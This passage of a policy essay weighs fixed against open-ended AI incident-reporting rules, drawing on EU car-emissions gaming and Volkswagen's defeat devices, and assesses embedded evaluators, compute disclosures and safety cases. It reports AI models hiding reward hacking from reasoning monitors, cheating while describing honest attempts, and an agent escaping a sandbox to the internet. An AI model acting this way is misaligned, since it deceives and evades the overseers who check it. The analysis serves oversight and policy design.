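1. a new optional field, to see whether it reaches the final database unchanged
2. an unfamiliar type with an anchor, to see whether the database counts it under the wider type
3. an unfamiliar essential field, to see whether the report waits for a person
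4. a version number slightly above the current one, to see whether the software still accepts the report.

The agency would then check every database that received a copy, and take the practice reports out only before it counts, as suggested earlier.

Neither of ETSI's specifications provides for drills like this. The OECD encourages national authorities to test its framework. It also plans to let the public submit incidents to its AI Incidents Monitor, which now draws on news reports. Real submissions will show whether people understand the questions, but they will test how the system handles an unknown field only if someone happens to send one. The nearest existing requirement is in a separate ETSI security standard, quoted in ETSI's Part 1, which obliges developers and operators to "create, test and maintain" a plan for managing AI incidents. A company could include a practice report in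 that test, although the quoted clause does not mention reporting formats.

ETSI could also begin with its Plugtests, long-running events at which companies connect their products to check that they work together. At an event for incident software, companies would probably have found the extra "A" within minutes. Judgement is harder to test in a drill. A made-up field with no meaning shows whether a database keeps unfamiliar information, but not whether the official who reads it will recognise a new kind of danger. To test that, some practice reports would need to describe a plausible incident in full, and somebody would have to check what the official did next.

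## Gaming fixed rules and open-ended ones

The main objection to extensible formats is that companies will abuse the freedom. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies gain by looking safe.
2. Open fields let them choose what to write.
3. The agency cannot tell an honest choice from a strategic one.
4. Therefore companies will game open standards more than fixed ones.

The first premise is mostly true, because a company that admits an incident draws more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. But companies have this motive to keep quiet whether the form is fixed or open-ended, so it doesn't show that open-ended forms are worse.

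Companies can also game open-ended rules. Google promised under a G7 code, and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported that the company still released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The part of the G7 code that Fortune quotes sets no deadline or format, so Google could release the model first and publish a card later, which it did. Poor reporting under flexible rules isn't always gaming, though. Many of the unnecessary custom tags in company accounts seem to come from small firms that don't know the standard list.

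The third premise depends on what the agency can see besides the report. If it has the server logs, it can check both free-text descriptions and ticked boxes. With only the report, it may miss a false tick too, though a false tick is easier to disprove later than a false description.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if fixed rules give companies less opportunity for gaming than open-ended ones do. European car emissions are a good test of this, because regulators fixed almost every detail of the official measurement and researchers have compared the results with emissions in real driving for over twenty years.

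### Europe's laboratory test for cars

The EU adopted limits on carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from new cars in 2009. The limits apply to the average official emissions of each manufacturer's cars, as measured in a laboratory test. Under the old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), every car ran on rollers through the same published sequence of speeds for about 20 minutes.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compares these official figures with fuel use on the road. Its measure is simple:

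gap = (road emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, give these results for the group:

| Test | Cars | Year registered | Source of road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid | 2001 | Drivers' own records | 4% |
| Old | Same | 2016 | Drivers' own records | about 37% |
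| Old | Same | 2018 | Drivers' own records | 30% |
| New | Same | 2018 | Drivers' own records | about 8% |
| New | Same | 2023 | Drivers' own records | 12% |
| New | Same | 2023 | On-board meters | 19% |
| New | Plug-in hybrid | 2021 | On-board meters | 265% |
| New | Plug-in hybrid | 2023 | On-board meters | 401% |

Some gap is normal, because people drive in heavy traffic and bad weather. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a 2017 review, confirmed that driving behaviour, traffic and a car's equipment all have a large influence. But these factors would have had to change enormously to widen the gap from 4% to 37% in fifteen years. Manufacturers more likely got better at the test. They could do this legally, for example by fully charging the battery beforehand so that the engine had less work.

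When people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Between 2009 and 2020, the average official emissions figure fell by 26% under the old test, but emissions on the road fell by only 12%, so more than half of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

#### Volkswagen's defeat devices

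Volkswagen went further and broke the law. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the full controls on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, only during tests. On the road it reduced those controls, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

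The scandal shows how a fixed test can help a cheat, although it concerned a different pollutant and so doesn't explain the CO2 gap. The test was so predictable that the software could recognise it. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by fitting cars with instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

#### The replacement test

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to real driving. The EU also introduced road tests with portable instruments, but these limit nitrogen oxides and particles, not CO2. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. National authorities must also check official CO2 figures by testing cars already in use, according to a European Commission report.

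The new test worked fairly well, reducing the gap for cars registered in 2018 from 30% to about 8%. The gap then started to grow again, although estimates of how much have changed. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, estimated it at 14.1% for 2022, but they had only about 2,700 cars from that year. Díaz and colleagues, who used later records from the same website, found 12% for 2023 and no further growth in 2024. That is a rise of about 0.8 percentage points a year under the new test, compared with 2.2 under the old one between 2001 and 2016.

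Carmakers had objected that figures from volunteer drivers are not fully representative, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The European Environment Agency explains that new cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021 so that the Commission can check whether official figures stay representative. The carmakers had a point, but this better data, from about 8 million cars, showed a larger gap than the drivers' records did. That is probably in part because the website's users mostly own their cars, and company cars tend to have larger gaps. The 19% gap from meters therefore can't be compared directly with the 8% gap from drivers' records in 2018.

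Plug-in hybrids have by far the largest gap between official and real-world emissions, and manufacturers don't need to manipulate laboratory tests to produce it. The official calculation assumes that owners drive much more of the distance on electricity than they actually do. A car with an official figure of 30 grams per kilometre and a gap of 401% emits about 150 grams. Manufacturers get credit for electric driving that never happens, so they have a reason to sell more of these cars. Including plug-in hybrids raises the average gap for 2021–2023 from 18% to 47%. The EU plans to adjust the assumption in 2027.

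A company can also game a fixed rule by staying outside its definition. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small family car, to meet the American definition of a light truck, because light trucks had a looser fuel-economy standard. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just below 10^26 operations, or argue that a breakout doesn't meet one condition of SB 53's definition of an incident.

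The car figures show that a fixed format doesn't prevent gaming by itself, and that regulators learned the size of the problem only when somebody measured emissions outside the test. The figures don't show that open-ended rules would have worked better. A manufacturer free to describe its cars' emissions in its own words would probably have described them favorably.

### When a written record becomes a target

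Reports about conduct can become misleading, as test results can. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

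This suggests that an agency should be careful about punishing what companies write in their reports. If companies are fined only for the failures they admit, they may report fewer failures even as more occur. An agency that used the reports to measure safety would then think the industry was improving.

But companies differ from models in several ways. Training adjusts a model over a huge number of attempts and strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, even if nobody decides to hide anything. A company files few reports, so it gets much less practice, but its lawyers can read the penalty clause and plan around it before it files the first one. Companies also have employees who may refuse to lie or may talk to a journalist, and a court can punish a false statement separately from the failure behind it. Unlike most regulators, Google's researchers could inspect the model's solutions and count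 the undisclosed shortcuts.

Records can also mislead when nobody has penalised their contents. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common training penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. So removing penalties on what reports say would not be enough to make them reliable.

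### A category designed against relabelling

Some researchers want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. A company under such a limit would have a reason to call its capabilities research something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that companies couldn't evade this way.

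They set three requirements for the category. Restricting the activities in it should slow AI progress substantially. It should still do so if companies change or redescribe their work to escape the category. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Counting all of an AI company's work would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower category because companies could then use their remaining computing power for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They consider it more acceptable to count harmless work as capabilities research than to miss work that speeds up progress. If some exclusions, such as the one for "narrow safety activities", prove too hard to judge, they suggest removing them.

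Suppose a company trains a model to find bugs in its training software, and calls this safety research because a bug could disable a monitor. This work would also speed up the training of better models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a related proposal, would count it as capabilities work, because it includes any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The company's stated motive would make no difference, which makes relabelling much harder than under a rule based on a project's purpose.

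A slowdown could hurt safety projects that count as capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. These safety projects would have to compete for that 20%, and managers might cancel them first. Westover and Sheffield consider it unimportant how the definition treats work that uses very little computing power. That is reasonable for one isolated project, but a company could divide a large project into a hundred small ones, so an auditor would need to add related projects together.

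A definition also needs some chance of exposing companies that misapply it. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe a random sample of projects outside the capabilities category, perhaps 30, chosen in proportion to the computing power they use. If a company has mislabelled a tenth of that computing power, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears in the sample is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

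If the company has mislabelled only 1%, the chance is about 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description, which would be difficult if the company chose the wording carefully.

Incident rules could borrow the same principle. If an agent used a login that nobody gave it, this could count as unauthorised access unless the company showed that the agent had permission. A vague account would not change the classification. However, this approach could produce many trivial reports, so it suits short notices better than full investigations.

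### Remedies

#### Unannounced changes of test

Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests would have been much harder to write if regulators had varied the test without warning. AI evaluators can vary their tests by adding secret tasks, but scores from different tests are hard to compare. To allow some comparison, they could keep part of the test fixed and replace the rest each time.

Suppose a developer's score rises by 30 points on the fixed tasks but only 5 on the new ones. The gap may mean the developer trained for the fixed tasks. The new tasks might just be harder, though, so evaluators should also give them to an older model before drawing any conclusion.

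The timing of assessments can also be predictable. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and other evaluators that periodic reports reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a product launch. An agency could go further and choose the assessment date itself.

Where an independent measurement exists, regulators can also take away the reward for gaming. The European Commission has to work out how it might adjust each manufacturer's CO2 performance from 2030 if its gap grows. As a simplified example, take a manufacturer with a target of 100 grams per kilometre whose gap widens from 15% to 20%. Its new target would be

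100 × 1.15 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 96 grams.

The meter readings would be the evidence, so nobody would have to prove that the manufacturer had cheated, and the manufacturer would gain nothing by improving only its official figure. AI regulators have no equivalent of a fuel meter yet, though developers' data on how their models perform in ordinary work could become one.

#### Penalties for omission

A penalty deters silence only if it is large compared with the cost of being honest. Suppose a company expects to lose $20 million in business if it reports an incident, and thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will discover the incident anyway. If it cares only about money, and discovery would cost it the same business, it compares

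- reporting: $20 million
- hiding: 10% × ($20 million + the penalty)

Hiding is cheaper unless the penalty exceeds $180 million, and SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The calculation overstates the incentive to hide, because real companies also worry about their reputations and criminal liability, but a fine of that size is unlikely to deter them by itself.

Omissions are also hard to prove, because a company can say that it didn't consider the missing information relevant. To address this, Dean and Larsen sensibly want companies to state explicitly that they are not using the most worrying loopholes, such as running capabilities research on computers that the disclosure doesn't cover. An incident form could likewise require a company to declare that no agent used a credential without permission, so a company that left out such an event would be making a false statement.

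Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures they propose in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel with greater liability, such as financial reports. They expect this to make executives check the figures internally before signing. They admit that companies could still game the categories without openly lying, and that staff could deceive their own leaders.

#### Safe harbours for early reports

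GovAI wants governments to try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions. In the example above, if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting from $20 million to $5 million but discovery would still cost the company $20 million, it would report even with no penalty, as long as the chance of discovery was above 25%. At 10%, a penalty of just over $30 million would be enough.

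American aviation has used a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. If they file within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

An AI version would need a clear starting point for the deadline. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, but one of its teams had noticed warning signs in May. If the ten days began when any employee noticed a problem, the company would have lost its protection weeks before the breach. If they began only when senior managers understood the problem, companies would have a reason to keep those managers uninformed. A better rule might start the ten days when any employee notices a problem, but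 allow extra time if the company can show that it passed the warning on promptly.

Companies could game a safe harbour too, by filing one vague sentence early to gain protection for everything that emerges later. The protection should therefore cover only facts a company has disclosed, and should end if the company withholds others. Victims should still be able to claim compensation. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This would help with routine failures, but so few companies train frontier models that readers could easily guess which one was behind a spectacular failure.

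#### Duties stated by purpose

A rule can also describe the result it is meant to secure and leave the means open. A 2007 EU regulation, for example, banned defeat devices and defined them by their effect rather than by listing forbidden kinds of software. It described a defeat device as a part of the car that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. This made Volkswagen's software illegal, even though the drafters could not have described it in advance and the fixed laboratory test had failed to catch the cars.

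Arnold and Llerena's proposal to require reports of events that would change the government's understanding of AI risk has the same advantage. A company could not avoid reporting an event by arguing that lawmakers had not foreseen what its agent did. But this duty is hard to enforce on its own, because an honest company may not know what would change an official's mind. It would work better as the last item on a list of specific events, with a penalty for omitting anything the company's own staff had treated as serious.

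Companies will also look for exceptions. The EU regulation allowed manufacturers to reduce emission controls when necessary to protect the engine, and several used this to justify software that reduced the controls in certain weather. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered cars whose exhaust controls were fully effective only between 15 °C and 33 °C. It ruled that the software was a defeat device, and that the exception could not cover a device that would normally have to operate for most of the year. Drafters of an AI reporting duty can expect similar arguments over exceptions for research, testing or trade secrets.

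## Checking reports that have no fixed form

When a reporting duty is defined by its purpose, the company chooses its own words, so somebody has to check both what it wrote and what it left out. For example, METR has used nonpublic information to review several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are long written arguments about the dangers of the company's models.

### Completeness, truth and coverage

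A report is complete if it contains every part the rules require, but it may still be false. Even a report that is both complete and true may leave out what matters. For example, the medical wholesaler's vague statement about its ordering tool is accurate and fits California's form, but it omits the employee's password.

A fixed schema mainly ensures completeness. Software can reject a form with an empty date field, but it can't check whether the date is right. A schema also helps a little with coverage. If the drafters think to include a field about passwords, the company has to answer a question it might prefer to avoid.

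METR (2026) found both other kinds of fault in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model, and its summary made a factual error by counting one missing answer as a "no". The report also had a gap in coverage, because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it, which METR thought could add to the danger.

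METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. A check for empty boxes on a form would have caught none of these problems, including the wrong count, which would have filled the box for survey results.

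### Access in place of a form

A company can write its report however it likes if an assessor can see the underlying evidence, because the assessor can compare the text with test results, logs and what employees say. In 2025, *The California Report* recommended independent checks on safety claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a similar arrangement under SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it.

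Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't simply publish the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. It wants them to understand its systems about as well as the company does.

Access also lets assessors start earlier. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors who receive only a finished model also can't examine the company's monitors and procedures. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, adds that many risks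 depend on these as much as on the model.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

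These terms are much better than those for a typical pre-release test. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on the assessors' announcements.

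| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, a test of its monitors | Sets its own priorities within that run |
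| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

The narrow scopes matter because a problem may arise outside them. The first warning sign before the Hugging Face breach came from a single training run, and an assessor limited to a different run would not have seen it.

Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

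Employees' statements are harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would know that something was left out but not what it was.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the agents' activity in the July breach, so these terms would keep findings about a similar model from the public. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee,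 and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. These assessments are pilots, so the criticism is mainly about how far they fall short of what Altman promised.

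### METR's test of the August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

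METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and in effect judged that the public report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than two. The fault was that the public version omitted how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Someone who read only the public version could not have noticed the omission.

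A separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured the acceleration itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. That doesn't prove the August sentence wrong. It describes October, and it includes speed-ups from every cause, whereas the sentence in August was about AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add together, AI alone would have raised the rate to

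1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times its earlier level.

#### What METR saw and what readers can check

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff did the work over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before the October agreement on employee-like access. METR held about fifteen interviews. It took no money, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

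METR saw data on both main stages of training, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to its list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

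Readers can examine the part of the argument that rests on Anthropic's capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got a ratio of 1.4. From the public evidence alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the acceleration was modest.

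Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's figure of two, or behind its guess that AI caused most of the change. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. The access was clearly useful to METR, which found a difference between the public and private reports. Everyone else has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is more independent and competent enough to judge the evidence.

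### Verified compute disclosures

Dean and Larsen propose a more structured disclosure that would show outsiders how an AI company uses its computing power without revealing what its researchers discovered. It would work in four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company keeps a database of every job that runs on its chips, measured in hours of chip use. For a research job, the entry gives its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It also links to any agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents that the job started. For work that serves customers, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the results feed into training. It includes a transcript unless the customer has an agreement that forbids storing one.
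2. **Classification.** AI tools and people sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, and estimate how much capacity was idle.
3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its methods, possible mistakes, an estimated error rate and descriptions of a random sample of projects outside the capabilities category.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

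In one illustration, capabilities research uses 64% of the company's computing power. Another 2% serves customers but produces material that the company later uses for training. Dean and Larsen count both as capabilities work, for a total of 66%.

Different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so the company has to convert chip hours to a common unit. Suppose it uses 100,000 hours of new chips for capabilities research and 100,000 hours of old chips to serve customers. If a new chip does three times as much work per hour as an old one, capabilities research uses 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of the total. If the company counts a new chip as doing only twice as much, the reported share falls to about 67%, so the disclosure must include the conversion ratios.

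This system is better than a written report at exposing omissions, because the shares have to add up to everything the company's chips did. An auditor could compare the total in the database with the chips the company owns and look for missing hours. A written risk report has no total, so a missing topic doesn't stand out. The auditor could still miss work on computers outside the disclosure, or jobs with false labels. Tamper-evident logs would reveal later changes to a label, but not that a label was false from the start.

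Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% despite that incentive. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail, so the figure is better read as a design target than a measurement.

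Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the purpose. If it means six percentage points of all computing power, it hardly matters in a description of a company that uses 66% for capabilities research. But Dean and Larsen also consider a 15% cap, and a company that reported 15% could then be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

The disclosure also measures a company's effort rather than the danger its models pose. It could show that the company spent less on capabilities research in the same month that its researchers found a far more efficient training method. An assessment like METR's would still be needed to find out what the models could do.

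### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The developer can choose the evidence but has to persuade the reader, and any gap in the argument weakens the case. With an incident form, by contrast, the company has done its duty once it fills in the fields accurately.

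OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as complementary to its safety cases, and Transluce will have access to safety case documentation. The four claims that Apollo will assess show what such an argument might look like:

1. training did not reward models for undermining their developer's controls
2. strong tests do not provoke them to do so
3. models have not tried it during internal use
4. monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

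The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose models made five attempts, and monitors had a 90% chance of detecting each one independently. The monitors would miss all five with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence. If they had only a 10% chance of detecting each attempt, they would miss all five with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. The company could truthfully report the same clean record in either case.

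Safety cases can also keep up with new capabilities without a change in format. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests would probably have relied on the sandboxes being isolated. That argument would have failed when an agent reached the open internet in May, and the company would have needed a better one before continuing the tests. This would have helped only if someone with a duty to update the case had heard about the breakout.

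METR's review of the February risk report found that the report's conclusion was right but that the evidence in it did not establish that conclusion. A regulator that applied the burden of proof strictly would have sent the report back. That seems reasonable when the subject is catastrophic risk, but it would add delay and cost for a company whose model was safe.

But the company should not be completely free to choose its main claim. Anthropic's February argument concerned models that automate R&D, and METR objected that R&D could accelerate greatly before that point. A regulator could set the main claim, such as "this model will not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe during internal use", and let the company decide how to argue for it. Reviewers would still need enough expertise to notice a danger the argument leaves out, because a well-organised argument can be persuasive but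 wrong.

### Weaknesses of access-based checking

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which are worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

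Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. An evaluator that wants to return next year therefore has a reason to soften its criticism.

METR's November reports are some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, which Gyges published in September. METR told readers that the August report could have been more informative and that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. But Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so the main finding matched the company's public position. A finding that threatened a profitable release would test METR's independence more.

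Assessors' right to publish refusals and redactions makes interference more visible, but a company can still end the arrangement. A law could prevent that by giving assessors a right of access that the company can't withdraw and barring them from financial ties to it. Companies would still have reasons to look safe, and assessors would still need employees' help to find out where to look.

There are also very few qualified assessors. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and its October assessment took about 2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks. Suppose five companies each needed four such assessments a year on each of four subjects. Those 80 assessments would take 2,200 person-weeks, or about 48 people working 46 weeks a year, which is more than METR's entire staff.

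Other organisations can take on some of the work. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. *Trust but Verify* calls on California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Routine checks, such as whether a company's published benchmark scores match its records, need less expertise than judging catastrophic risk, so larger audit firms could probably do them sooner.

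Freely written assessments are also hard to compare. If METR calls one company's risk "low" and Apollo calls another's "acceptable", readers can't tell which company is safer. Even members of METR's own team disagreed about Anthropic's rate of progress. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

The same assessor could examine several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. Two assessors could also judge the same evidence separately to show how much the result depends on the assessor.

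Assessors can also report the conditions of their work in a fixed form without fixing the form of their findings. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such a form could list what the assessor requested, what the company refused and how much of the important evidence the company redacted. METR already publishes redaction statements. In its four-company report, METR said that, except where noted, no company had redacted further information important to its conclusions. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had to disclose that the company had redacted most of the key evidence.

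## Who may revise a standard, and how fast

A new incident category or a lower compute threshold has no effect until someone with the authority adopts it. Changing SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, takes an act of the California legislature. A developer can rewrite its own safety framework in an afternoon. Agencies, the European Commission, standards bodies and the keepers of technical registries are usually faster than a legislature but slower than a developer.

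### How long each route takes

| Route | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| California statute | SB 53: introduced 7 January 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| California agency rule | Privacy agency's rules on automated decisions: proposed 22 November 2024, in force 1 January 2026 | 13 months |
| EU statute | AI Act: proposed 21 April 2021, in force 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU delegated act | Company-size thresholds: draft 13 September 2023, in force 24 December 2023 | 3 months |
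| EU guidance | Guidelines on general-purpose models: consultation 22 April 2025, published 18 July 2025 | 3 months |
| ISO revision | ISO/IEC 27001 on information security: editions of 2013 and 2022 | 9 years between editions |
| Registry entry | ICD code for COVID-19: assigned 31 January 2020, in use in the US 1 April 2020 | 2 months |
| Developer's own framework | Anthropic's security standard: changed 14 May 2025, first applied 22 May 2025 | 8 days |

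These are single examples that don't all measure the same thing, but they cast doubt on the common assumption that an agency always moves faster than a legislature. California's privacy agency spent a month longer on formal rulemaking than lawmakers spent on SB 53, and it had been collecting preliminary comments since February 2023. SB 53 also had a head start, because it reused ideas from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

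A delegated act lets the European Commission change less essential parts of an EU law, under a power granted by that law. The one in the table raised the financial thresholds that separate small companies from large ones, to account for inflation. The procedure took only about three months, but the Commission first used it to raise the thresholds ten years after the law passed, even though the law required a review at least every five years.

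ISO's national members vote at least every five years on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. ISO and IEC published their standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, so the first vote could come as late as 2028. A revision may then take up to three years, and companies need time to adopt it. For example, companies with certificates under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition.

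The COVID-19 code was added quickly because the ICD's editors had set aside a block of codes for emergencies, so nobody had to rewrite the classification. American health officials began using the code six months before their usual October update. Internet engineers add values to TLS registries in a similar way. Under rules adopted in 2018, designated experts normally get three weeks to review a request.

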